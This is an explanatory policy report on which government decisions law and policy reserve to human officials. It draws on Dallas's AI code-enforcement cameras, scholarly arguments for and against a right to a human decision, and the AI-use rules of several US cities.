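# Which Government Decisions Should Be Reserved to Human Judgment

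## What it means for AI to inform a government decision but not make it

A reserved decision is a government decision that law or policy requires a person to make. Cities, states and national governments have reserved decisions such as fines, criminal charges, hiring and the loss of benefits. Artificial intelligence (AI) may still find the case, summarize it and suggest an answer, but an official must make the decision.

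These rules depend on a distinction between informing a decision and determining it. AI informs a decision when a person could reach a different result on the record (the documents, photographs and testimony in the case) and would do so if the record required it. It determines the decision when its output settles the result in practice. An official's signature doesn't show which of these happened, because a signed notice looks the same whether the official spent an hour with the file or no time at all.

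AI in government covers a wide range of software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into five categories: hand-coded systems, whose rules a programmer wrote; glass-box systems, which learn from data and which people can readily inspect; black-box systems, which also learn from data but which people cannot readily inspect; general-purpose systems, such as chatbots; and agentic systems, which carry out tasks themselves. Other scholars sort systems by whether the AI suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgment. Rystrøm and colleagues find that too coarse, since a system that only "suggests" might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of text. Legal definitions can be very broad. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), a statute on criminal justice decisions, covers "any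 machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions. This definition includes both hand-coded formulas and chatbots.

### One fine, step by step

Dallas, Texas, uses cameras on the trucks that collect brush and bulky trash to look for violations of the city's property code. If a truck passes a house with a sagging porch, six steps come before the owner pays a fine: finding, summary, score, recommendation, signature and appeal. Dallas uses AI for the early steps. Using it for the later ones is hypothetical, but easy to imagine.

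The first step in code enforcement is finding possible violations, and Dallas uses AI-powered cameras to do it. The cameras take still photos of what is visible from the public right-of-way, so that inspectors can spend less time driving around and concentrate on the "highest-impact locations," according to the City of Dallas' *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025). Popular Science's *Garbage trucks analyze thousands of homes with AI-powered cameras* reports that the software, made by the Alabama company City Detect, looks for things like tall grass, litter, graffiti and collapsing roofs. It detected 21,000 possible violations in four months, according to KERA News' *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods* (2026). If the software passes over a house, the city leaves the owner alone unless a neighbor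 complains or an inspector happens by. To that extent, the software has decided the case without any official signing off.

The next step is the summary. The Dallas records pair each photo with a date, a time and a brief description, and vendors sell more elaborate versions. Forerunner's *Responsible AI in Code Enforcement* advertises software that identifies potential violations in property photos and writes concise summaries for staff. Suppose the file includes the owner's repair permit for the porch, but the summary omits it. An official who reads only the summary won't know about the permit, and the omission may decide the matter.

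The software also gives each detection a "blight score" from 1 (least severe) to 4 (most severe). City officials told reporters that they use the score only to decide which detections a code officer reviews first. *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an earlier council briefing, in August 2025, at which officials discussed sending staff to properties with a 3 or 4 and perhaps mailing educational notices to those with a 1 or 2. Under that plan, the score would partly determine who gets a visit and who gets a letter before any officer had assessed the property.

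Dallas leaves the recommendation to its employees, who review the detections and choose whether to send a notice, take some other action or drop the matter. A city could also use software for part of this work. Forerunner's product already drafts violation notices that refer to the relevant regulations. If it also proposed a fine, the proposal's influence would depend on the official's discretion, meaning the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes on the same facts. The Dallas City Code requires the total penalty for a violation to fall between a minimum and a maximum, so the hearing officer (the official who rules on contested citations) has to choose a figure and could easily adopt the one the software suggests. In San Luis Obispo, California, the council sets the fines and the hearing officer determines only whether the violation occurred, according to the city's *Administrative Citation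 Appeals Process*. AI could still settle that question there, but not the amount of the fine.

Most detections by the AI cameras on Dallas trash trucks have not reached the point where an official signs a citation. By mid-September 2026, the city had sent about 3,700 courtesy notices, which ask owners to fix a problem voluntarily and carry no penalty themselves. It had also opened 300 new enforcement cases and issued 57 citations at 34 properties. FOX 4's *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices* summarizes a city memo that limits citations to cases where a code officer has inspected the property in person and given the owner notice. An officer who sees that a flagged porch is sound can leave without issuing a citation, so AI informs the decision to cite but does not make it.

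Without the visit, the officer still signs the citation, but relies on a photo, a summary and a drafted notice, all selected or written by the same software. Little in that file could contradict the software. Even with a fuller file, the officer may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Under the City of Dallas' *Civil Citations FAQ*, the owner must appear within 31 days for a conference with an assistant city attorney and may then request a full hearing. If the hearing officer finds the owner liable, the owner can appeal to municipal court. Section 54.044 of the Texas Local Government Code requires the owner to file that petition before the 31st day after the hearing officer's determination is filed, and the appeal does not by itself stop the city from enforcing the order.

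A hearing brings in a second person, but that person may not check the AI's result either. The Dallas City Code treats an owner who never answers the citation as having admitted liability. Once the city proves that it served the citation, the hearing officer must issue an order and assess a penalty, without anyone having to check whether the porch was really sagging. Rules of evidence can have a similar effect. Under the municipal code of Bakersfield, California, the citation and any further report from the enforcement officer are prima facie evidence at the appeal, which means they are enough to establish the facts in them unless the owner rebuts them. If software drafted the report, it is then up to the owner to rebut the software's account of the porch.

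Human review is a person's examination of an AI output before or after it takes effect, so the officer's inspection and the owner's hearing can both qualify. Some rules define the term more narrowly. In the *Model Municipal Ordinance*, a template for local governments, it means that a qualified municipal employee must evaluate and verify the output before anyone uses it to inform or make a final decision. The template also requires employees to exercise independent judgment and retain the authority to override the software. It lets residents request a separate review after a decision if they believe AI materially influenced it.

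### Five kinds of decision

The porch case involves enforcement, but most or all of its six steps also occur in other parts of government. Reserved decisions fall into five broad kinds.

- Enforcement decisions apply a public rule to a person or business that may have broken it. Whether to fine the owner of the porch is one.
- Charging decisions belong to prosecutors. A prosecutor with a shoplifting case, for example, chooses whether to bring a charge at all and, if so, which one.
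- Use-of-force review is the official inquiry, after the event, into whether an officer's force was lawful and within policy. A police department might have to decide whether an officer was right to fire a stun gun at a man who was running away.
- Personnel fitness covers who is suitable for a public job and who may stay in it. Part of it is fitness for duty: whether an employee is medically, psychologically or by conduct able to do the job. Whether a firefighter can return to the engine after a back injury is a question of this kind.
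- Other determinations that affect rights make up the rest. An agency's decision to end a family's housing aid is an example.

Many of the decisions at stake are adverse, meaning that they take something from a person or refuse it, such as a fine, a charge, a dismissal or a denied benefit. Officials' discretion over these decisions varies widely, from a prosecutor, who usually has plenty, to a clerk who checks a family's income against a fixed limit and has almost none, although someone still has to establish what the income was.

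### Four ways to word the line

Rules that reserve a decision use four main wordings, and they would treat the porch differently.

The lightest restriction forbids only fully automated decisions. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) prohibits such decisions when they substantially affect a person's rights or safety and there is "no meaningful human oversight". The *Model Municipal Ordinance* similarly bars AI from independently making final determinations on enforcement, benefits or permits without meaningful human review, unless the governing body authorizes it through a public process. Under this wording, the software could find the porch, summarize the file, score it and propose the fine, as long as an official exercised meaningful oversight before the fine took effect. How much the official must do depends on what "meaningful" means, which the San José policy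 does not define.

A sole basis test forbids decisions based on AI output alone. Under this test, a city could use software to help decide whether to fine a property owner if something else, such as a neighbor's complaint, also counted toward the decision, even if the software's output counted for far more.

The principal basis test sets a higher threshold, which is met when AI output is the main justification for a decision. This is the US federal test. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the government's personnel agency, calls it "functional, not formal", so a human approval does not settle whether the threshold is met. Used as a limit on code enforcement, the test would permit the fine if the officer's own inspection justified it, but not if the officer had merely adopted the software's conclusion.

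The remaining wording requires a named official to make the decision. The Code of Virginia assigns decisions on matters such as pre-trial release, prosecution and sentencing to "the judicial officer or other person charged with making such decision", and it prohibits making them "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The statute does not cover code enforcement, but a city that borrowed its wording could let software recommend a fine as long as the official legally responsible for that decision made it, rather than a clerk simply signing off on it. The wording does not specify how much weight that official may give the recommendation.

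A rule can combine these four, and the same wording may be stricter in one place than another because of the other requirements around it. For example, an in-person inspection requirement like the one in Dallas would give an official something besides AI output to rely on under any of the four.

### Reserving a decision, banning a tool, regulating a system

Bans and regulation often appear beside reserved decisions, sometimes in the same list. A ban prohibits a tool, or a particular use of it, even under careful human supervision. Regulation lets an agency use a system if the agency meets certain conditions, such as testing the system or disclosing it to the public.

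San José's policy combines bans, a reservation and regulation in four pages. Its list of prohibited uses includes real-time and covert biometric identification (recognizing people by their faces or other bodily traits), emotion analysis and social scoring. Human review does not make these uses acceptable. The list also includes fully automated decisions, but that entry works as a reservation because the same software becomes acceptable once a person exercises meaningful oversight. Elsewhere, the policy regulates the use of AI. Staff must put AI systems through a risk review, obtain technical documentation about them and follow a response plan if something goes wrong.

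The federal test shows why it helps to distinguish these. An AI use is high-impact if it meets the principal basis test for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to employment. High-impact uses need minimum safeguards unless an agency obtains a waiver, but Kupor reminds agencies that the high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption".

In Dallas, a ban on camera-based code enforcement would take the cameras off the trucks. Regulation might leave them there but require the city to publish what the software does, as the *Model Municipal Ordinance* would, or to test how often it mistakes a sound porch for a sagging one. A rule that reserved the decision to fine would apply when an official decides whether the owner should pay, and would not restrict the cameras or the software.

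## Reasons for reserving a decision to a person, and the case against

Few people want either human officials or software to make every government decision. People disagree about which features of a decision justify reserving it to a person. Scholars and officials have proposed six main features: how much harm the decision can do, whether anyone can undo the harm, whether the law leaves discretion, whether the case needs judgment that no general rule captures, whether the decider could be in the subject's position, and whether someone must answer for the result.

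Two invented cases help test these criteria. In the first, a camera photographs a car beside an expired meter, and the driver faces a $60 parking fine. In the second, a prosecutor must decide whether to charge a man with murder for smothering his dying wife, who he says begged him to do it. Suppose that in both cases software could read the whole file and propose an answer.

### Harm, and whether anyone can undo it

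The argument from harm holds that officials, who can't check every decision, should check those where a mistake would do the most harm. Every way of deciding produces some errors, and a person who checks the software's answer will catch some of them. A driver wrongly fined for parking loses $60 and an afternoon, while someone wrongly charged with murder can spend months in jail before trial, lose their job and be publicly disgraced, even if the jury acquits. On this argument, software may issue the parking fine, but a person must decide whether to bring the murder charge.

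The case for reserving high-stakes decisions to people depends on their catching errors, and the scholar Ben Green, among others, doubts that they can do the checking such rules require. If software made fewer mistakes than prosecutors do, high stakes would be a reason to use it. The harm in a single case can also be a poor guide to the total harm. A clerk who misreads a parking rule wrongs the drivers who come before that clerk, but a coding error could wrong every driver in the city, and 100,000 mistaken fines of $60 come to $6 million. That risk is a good reason for a person to examine the system, but not to examine each ticket.

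Reversibility is a separate argument. If officials can fully and easily correct a mistake later, they can let software make the initial decision. A city can refund a $60 ticket, but nobody can give back months in jail. However, the driver has to notice the mistake and contest the ticket to get the refund, and an ignored ticket can lead to late fees and a towed car. A better test is what happens to a person who does nothing. Under that test, a city might automate the ticket but require a person to decide whether to tow the car. The murder charge may also be hard to undo, because even if the prosecutor dropped it the next morning, the police might already have arrested the husband and the local news might have named him.

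### Rules and discretion

The best-known argument from discretion comes from *Technological Due Process*, by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron (2008). She points out that software fixes the outcome for a given set of facts in advance, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules. Some policies are instead standards, which require an official to weigh circumstances that nobody could list beforehand. Citron concludes that agencies should not automate standards, which can be recognized by the wording of the law. It may provide that an official "may" act, let people plead extenuating circumstances, or use vague terms that require the official to balance conflicting aims. Germany's administrative procedure law makes a similar distinction.

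The parking fine involves both rules and judgment. Whether the meter had expired and how much the driver owes are matters of rule. But suppose the ordinance lets a clerk cancel a ticket for good cause, and the driver writes that she left the car to help a stranger who had collapsed. Someone has to decide whether that counts as good cause. Much less of the murder charge can be automated. The prosecutor may charge murder, charge a lesser crime or decline to charge, and no statute specifies how much weight to give a dying woman's plea.

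Discretion also lets officials act on prejudice. Citron concedes that a prejudiced official would harm one group more consistently than a programmer's mistakes would. She would still keep discretion but structure it with software, which could list the factors to consider and require officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. She prefers well-built automation where consistency matters more than flexibility, or where human bias is a bigger danger than automation bias.

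Her argument dates from a time when programmers wrote government systems rule by rule. A general-purpose chatbot can now read the driver's letter, apply the words "good cause" to it and write a plausible paragraph of reasons. So software can now apply a standard, but the fact that a decision involves discretion doesn't settle whether software should make it.

### The individual case

One reason it perhaps shouldn't is that people deserve individual attention. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. He calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. With its premises spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

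- The state owes people decisions about their own cases.
- Software that learns from data reaches its answers by generalizing from other people's cases.
- So the state must have a person decide.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq disputes the second premise. He points out that people generalize too, and that an agency can give software evidence about the individual. He thinks the argument is strongest when the state blames someone for a past act, and he explains why with an example from philosophy. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has better grounds for believing it, because she would have believed otherwise if the screen had been another color.

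Statistics can be good enough for a prediction, such as whether a defendant will come back to court, but they are a poor basis for blame. If the state punishes people because of what others like them tend to do, the punishment doesn't depend on their own conduct and won't deter them. A system that blamed a man for his wife's killing because husbands commit a large share of such killings would be betting on his guilt. His confession would be evidence about what he did, as would a photograph of a driver's car at the meter in a parking case.

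This distinction, however, only restricts what counts as evidence, so a legislature could apply it to officials and software alike by forbidding both to treat group statistics as proof of a past act. Huq doubts that it can support a general right to a human decision, partly because governments mostly use machine learning to predict. The truly unusual case still supports Binns's argument. A person can decide that a fact that has never counted before, such as a stranger's collapse beside a parking meter, should count now. Someone who thinks a chatbot can also do that will need a different reason to object to automated decisions.

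### Standing in the other person's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a reason to reserve decisions to people that would hold even if machines became better at every task. Their reason is democratic equality, which they take to require that those who make decisions be open to having the same decisions made about them, so that each can think "there but for the grace of God go I." Software can't be a defendant, so they argue that it shouldn't be a juror or a judge, at least until the legal system has what they call "robo-defendants."

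The criminal jury is their main example, and a murder trial fits the argument well. The decision to charge is a harder case. Prosecutors have largely unreviewable power to decline a case, so Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, suggests that human judgment may have intrinsic value there. But he thinks the practical benefits of an automated prosecutor might outweigh the loss, since a human judge or jury would still make the ultimate decision. He also objects to comparing software with an ideal prosecutor, because prosecutors have an ethical duty to ensure procedural justice and, in his view, don't consistently fulfill it.

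The parking fine is a difficult case for the role-reversal criterion. A parking clerk can get a ticket as easily as a juror can be accused of a crime, so the criterion, taken literally, would reserve both decisions to people. Its defenders could limit it to decisions that call for judgment and say that an expired meter calls for none, but then discretion, rather than role reversal, would distinguish the two cases.

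Another objection comes from Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), who argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, defend their position by appealing to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. If mercy is a lenient outcome, software can recommend one for the husband. Software can't supply mercy if it is something that one vulnerable person shows another, but the husband might reasonably care more about the charge than about the attitude of whoever chose it.

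### Someone to answer for the result

The last criterion rests on the idea that official power is acceptable only if someone has to explain how they used it and can suffer for abusing it. Software can't lose its job or face voters, so on this view a person must make the decision.

This conclusion is too strong for the parking fine, because a city's parking director can answer for the cameras' error rate without looking at any tickets. The conclusion is more persuasive for the murder charge, because voters in most of the United States can remove the district attorney, and there are few other checks on a prosecutor who declines a case.

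Even there, a name on a document may not be enough. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, says outsiders need to know which official or institution is responsible for a decision and also to understand the reasons and evidence behind it. A prosecutor who signs a charging memo written by a chatbot shows who is responsible but may not make the reasons and evidence clear. In *The Automated Administrative State*, drafted in 2020, Citron and Ryan Calo argue that agencies hold their powers because they are supposed to have expertise and adapt quickly, and that an agency that automates gives up the qualities that justified its authority. They would let agencies use only technology that strengthens those qualities.

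### What the federal government may not contract out

US law already had a doctrine for reserving tasks to accountable people, although it was meant to limit what work the government could give to contractors. An "inherently governmental function" is one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Policy Letter 11-01, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2011, explains how to identify one, and section 7.503 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) lists examples. Some functions qualify because they exercise the sovereign power of the United States. Others qualify because they involve discretion to commit the government to one course of action when others are open, and neither existing policy nor official oversight sufficiently limits the choice.

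Of the five kinds of decision that governments reserve, charging fits the doctrine best, since the FAR list includes the control of prosecutions. The list partly covers personnel fitness, through its entries on selecting people for federal jobs and directing federal employees. It also covers some other determinations that affect rights, such as hearings on eligibility for government programs. For enforcement, the list includes approving federal inspections and adjudicating cases, but contractors may collect certain fines when the amount is fixed or easy to calculate. The list doesn't name use-of-force review, although a review that turned into a criminal investigation would come under another entry. The doctrine governs only federal work, so it doesn't limit how a city handles parking tickets.

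Some of the reasons for keeping government decisions from contractors apply to software better than others. The concern about accountability applies, because if a contractor's employee is too far from the voters to control a prosecution, a computer program is too. The concern about losing skills also applies, since an agency whose staff no longer judge cases will struggle to notice when a contractor or a model judges them badly. The concern about conflicts of interest applies only in part, because software has no profit motive, though a vendor that earns a fee for each violation does.

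The doctrine also has a gap, because its test is who performs the task, and an employee who signs whatever the software proposes still meets it. Policy Letter 11-01 addresses a similar problem with contractors. They may gather facts and develop options, but not if their work is so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it preempts the official's decision. Applied to software, that limit would be very close to the line between informing a decision and determining it.

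### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq accepts that many government algorithms are badly flawed, but he denies that a human decision is the remedy. His argument concerns decisions about matters such as welfare, hiring and bail, which agencies make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict well.

Huq tests his view on the hard case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a single error doesn't prove that someone was wronged. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so society already tolerates some wrongful convictions. He would ask whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, and he thinks adding a human reviewer would probably increase the total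 number of errors. He argues that the state owes her "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one." He calls this a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards.

He also gives an example of how preferring human judgment can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide, and it found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

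The best reply to Huq's treatment of Taylor is an argument Citron made twelve years earlier. She imagines a hearing for a child whose Medicaid coverage Colorado's benefits software has abruptly ended. The hearing might need an expert witness, which seems too expensive for one child's case, but if the expert finds a distortion in the code, the state can fix it and prevent thousands of other errors. Individual review can therefore help systemic review rather than compete with it. People who receive wrong decisions are often the first to know that a system is broken, so an agency that won't hear them will have a harder time calibrating it.

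Huq himself thinks machine decisions are unsuitable where data are lacking, where there is nothing well defined to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component, as many questions in criminal and civil cases do. His argument can therefore fairly be applied to the parking fine but not to the murder charge. He also leaves open what calibration would require for due process, privacy and equality, among other questions.

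Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defend automation on constitutional grounds in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). US law lets Congress delegate power to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A machine-learning system can't work without a mathematically stated goal, so they argue that delegation to an algorithm can easily satisfy this requirement. Courts are more suspicious of delegation to private parties, who have interests of their own, which an algorithm lacks. On this view, the officials who choose the goal and decide which errors to tolerate are still in charge.

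Citron's evidence from Colorado suggests that programmers may be making policy, which they have no legal authority to do. They change rules when they translate them into code, often without meaning to. Colorado's software asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars, which she thinks arguably amounted to a new rule. The constitutional argument also fits some software better than others. A bail tool has a stated goal, such as predicting who will miss a court date, but an official who tells a chatbot to propose an appropriate charge has not stated a comparable goal.

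Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, bases his case for algorithms on human error in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022). Officials are biased, so their mistakes lean in one direction. In a bail study that Sunstein often cites, judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Officials are also noisy, meaning that two officials, or the same official on different days, will treat the same case differently. One clerk might cancel the ticket of the driver who stopped to help while another upholds it, and neither the driver nor the public benefits from that inconsistency. An algorithm removes noise by giving the same answer to the same facts, and Sunstein thinks a well-designed one can also reduce bias.

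Sunstein acknowledges that an algorithm can repeat the discrimination in its data. Another objection is that some variation between officials is legitimate, because voters in one county may have elected a more lenient prosecutor than voters in the next. A third is that the promise of no noise applies only to fixed formulas. Chatbots can give different answers to the same file when someone rewords the request, and even when the wording stays the same.

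Sunstein is surely right that the comparison has to be with real officials. Henderson cites a test that the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed, which compares a program with ten average performers in a field. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call for more research comparing AI with human decision-makers because they think it can reveal things about both.

### Sorting decisions by type

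Caputo proposes to stop looking for a single answer and to give AI a different role in each of three types of administrative action.

He expects AI to help most with high-volume adjudication that involves little discretion, such as decisions on benefits and permits. It could process applications, flag unusual cases and write explanations of why people lost and what evidence might change the result. He starts with AI as an aid to human adjudicators, but suggests that agencies might eventually concentrate adjudication in a few specialized systems. A court-ordered change to an algorithm corrects every later case, while a successful appeal against one biased official among a thousand corrects only one decision.

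For technical rules, such as air quality standards, AI would summarize evidence and make expert judgment easier to audit without replacing it. For choices that turn on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, AI should set out the options and show who gains and loses, but not decide. Letting AI decide risks what Caputo calls "values laundering," in which a moral choice passes for a neutral calculation.

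The parking fine clearly belongs with the high-volume cases. Caputo writes about agencies, not prosecutors, but the murder charge is closer to the choices about values. The cases in between are harder. He places disability claims in the low-discretion group, yet deciding whether a person's pain prevents her from working requires judgment. Someone also has to classify each decision, and an agency with a backlog has an incentive to classify its own as low-discretion.

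His oversight proposals do fill in part of what Huq left open. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. An important enough change to a model would require new legal process, as amending a rule does. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

### What the public accepts

None of these arguments depends on public opinion, but a city that automates its parking appeals will learn what the public thinks. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 US adults, matched to the population on sex, age and political affiliation. The survey covered 100 uses and treatments of AI, half personal and half organizational. Each participant saw 12 items chosen at random from one half, so roughly 70 people rated each item. For each item,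 participants ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated its acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

| Use of AI | Mean acceptability | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determining criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
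| Making hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 68% |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Evaluating employees and deciding promotions | 3.64 | 41% | 64% |
| Automatically issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 52% |

All six fall below 4, the neutral point, so on average people disliked even the automatic traffic ticket. They disliked automated sentencing far more, which fits the criterion of harm. Across all 100 items, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. A perceived loss of accountability significantly lowered the ratings of organizational uses but not of personal ones, so people seem to expect someone to answer for what an institution does to them.

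Opinions may shift as AI becomes familiar. Participants with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), but a survey taken at one time can't show whether experience made people more accepting or more accepting people had used AI more. The survey also didn't cover a murder charge, or compare the same decision with and without a human reviewer. The items on sentencing and hiring specified "without human review," while those on benefits and traffic tickets did not, so some of the gap between them may come from the wording.

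## Restricted uses in US city, police and state rules

No broad federal law governs how US cities use AI, and some states have no law on it either. Boise's *City Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation*, rewritten in January 2026, gives that gap as a reason for making local rules. KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Tyler Technologies, which found that only a third of public sector leaders have a defined AI policy.

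Most city AI policies are largely about confidential data, fact-checking and purchasing. They often include only a sentence or two on who has to make a decision, so a lot depends on the wording.

### Variations on San José's ban

Other cities have bans much like San José's on fully automated decisions that affect rights or safety, partly because many of them start from the same draft. *Culver City and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (City of Culver City, 2026) credits the first version of the city's policy to the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 state and local agencies. In a *Staff Report* (2025), Aniz Alani, the city attorney of Dripping Springs, Texas, also names a coalition model as the main basis for that city's policy.

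The ban in Culver City, California, covers decisions that "substantially impact individuals," with no mention of rights or safety, so a mistaken $900 water bill would probably count there but might not in San José. Culver City's ban is weaker in another respect, because it applies only to decisions that "do not require any meaningful human oversight." If a written procedure tells a supervisor to review every decision, the ban does not apply, even if the supervisor never opens a file. San José's ban depends on whether the oversight takes place.

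Boise has a much fuller definition of a substantial impact. It covers any AI-enabled decision or recommendation that can do one of the following:

- approve, deny or meaningfully change access to city services, permits, benefits, funding or enforcement actions
- affect someone's employment status, pay, promotion or discipline
- restrict someone's rights or their access to city facilities and programs.

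Boise bans automated decisions with these effects if they lack meaningful human oversight. Even when a person makes the final decision, the use of AI can be "high-risk," in which case the city must review it and add safeguards. The high-risk category includes using AI to "prioritize" enforcement actions. Dallas's blight score would therefore be high-risk in Boise, even though no one is fined by the score itself.

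Some of the rules are loosely drafted. Boise classes automated decision-making with "limited or no meaningful human review" as high-risk, which suggests the city might allow it with safeguards, but its list of prohibited uses seems to rule much of it out. Boise also lists covert biometric identification and social scoring as examples of automated decisions without oversight, whereas San José bans both outright. A Boise department could therefore argue that covert facial recognition is acceptable as long as an employee supervises it.

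The *AI & LLM Acceptable Use Policy* drafted for Whitewater, Wisconsin, sets no threshold for its restriction. It states that "automated final decision systems are not permitted" and that staff must make the final decisions that affect the public. Taken literally, this would stop software from confirming a picnic shelter booking, a decision that hardly needs human review. Software can do the work that comes before a final decision if staff document its results and methods and department heads periodically check that it is still reliable and fair.

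Cities also disagree about who should answer for a mistake. Boise says that accountability for the final content "rests solely with the human reviewer." Culver City promises that employees won't face discipline for an AI system's inaccuracies if they used it in good faith and followed city policy and their training. Boise's rule gives reviewers a strong reason to check the output, but it could make a clerk with 200 files a day take the blame for a manager's bad purchase. Culver City's rule better protects the clerk, but if a decision is reserved to humans because someone must answer for it, the city needs to hold someone else responsible, such as the official who chose the system.

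### Naming the decision or the kind of work

The *Model Municipal Ordinance* lists enforcement actions, benefits, permits and "other decisions affecting residents." Almost anything a city does affects residents, so the last phrase makes the specific items matter less. It also leaves some doubt about people who live elsewhere, such as a driver from the next town or an outside applicant for a city job. The ordinance has an unusual exception for uses that the governing body authorizes in public, so council members who want software to renew permits must say so openly.

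Heber City, Utah, approved a much narrower rule in April 2026. Staff may not use AI for decisions like hiring or firing, according to KPCW's *Heber City sets guardrails on AI use with new policy* (2026). Managers should have little trouble recognizing a hiring or firing decision, but it's harder to say what counts as using AI for one. A manager who asks a chatbot to rank 80 applicants and interviews only the top five still chooses whom to hire, but has used the chatbot's ranking to reject the other 75.

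Two Massachusetts cities have been considering ordinances on government use of AI. *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026) reports that Somerville councilors introduced a draft that would ban automated housing decisions and AI-written police reports. It was still a draft in mid-November 2026. In North Adams, Council President Ashley Shade spent more than a year on a proposal that borrows from other communities' ordinances. She told a committee that she could find nothing like it in the state, according to iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*.

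The City of Colorado Springs' *Generative Artificial Intelligence ("GenAI")* (2024) bars employees from using generative AI for "operational decision making in legal and public safety matters." This goes further than reserving decisions to humans, because the ban makes no exception for human review. A police commander who asked a chatbot where to send patrols would break the rule even if they rejected its answer. The regulation doesn't define "operational" or "public safety," so it is unclear whether the ban covers, for example, a disciplinary case against an officer. The IT Department can grant exceptions based on the risk to the city, but the regulation specifically describes only one, for unapproved AI platforms.

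Colorado Springs also keeps generative AI out of criminal justice documents and anything likely to come before a court or legislative body, such as city council minutes. Heber City's leaders, by contrast, hope to use AI for meeting minutes. Minutes record decisions people have already made, but courts and officials may rely on them later, and a mistake could change what people think the council decided.

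An earlier version of the City of Eureka, California's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* prohibited using AI to create work that requires a professional license, such as legal, engineering or surveying work. In 2026, the council voted 5–0 for a revised policy with an amendment that prohibits employees from using AI for work outside their expertise, according to Government Technology's *Eureka Revises AI Policy After Debate on Privacy, Jobs and Ethics*. Councilmember Kati Moulton argued that someone who can't check computer code for harmful effects shouldn't have AI write it.

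The license rule forbids a city engineer from using AI to draft plans for a footbridge because the work requires a licensed engineer, while the expertise rule allows it because an engineer can spot the mistakes. The expertise rule makes more sense if the aim is to catch errors, and it also covers the many government decisions that need no license, such as code enforcement fines. However, an expert may not take the time to check the AI's work.

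Firefighters and road crews in these cities are subject to the same lists of restricted uses as other city employees. San José's policy covers all AI systems the city deploys, Boise's covers all city employees, and neither has separate rules for fire or public works. In Colorado Springs, "public safety" presumably includes the fire department, so a battalion chief couldn't ask a chatbot whether to send a crew into a burning warehouse. None of the three mentions fire inspections or the order in which a city repairs its streets.

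### Requiring approval first

Some cities focus on who may approve a new use of AI. On October 8, 2026, the council in Palm Desert, California, voted 5–0 for a policy with three levels of risk (Makinen, *Palm Desert City Council passes new AI policy*, 2026). Staff can use approved tools for low-risk work such as drafting documents. Higher-risk uses, including AI-assisted recommendations, need approval from both a department director and the city manager, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Desert City Council Approves New AI Policy for City Employees* (2026). The proposal had required only one of these approvals, according to an earlier NBC Palm Springs report, *Palm Desert City Council to Consider Adopting AI Policy for City Work* (2026).

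The NBC Palm Springs report on the proposal gave three examples of moderate or high risk: AI that could access sensitive city information, communicate or act without prior human approval, or commit the city legally or financially. These are mostly risks to the city itself. A program that used public data to recommend which businesses should lose their permits would fit none of the examples, although the adopted policy would apparently cover it as an AI-assisted recommendation.

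Under the *AI Use Policy* (2025) of San Rafael, California, the city's digital service director rates each technology as low-, medium- or high-risk. The director can approve low-risk requests alone but must involve the city clerk, the risk manager and the assistant city managers in medium- and high-risk requests.

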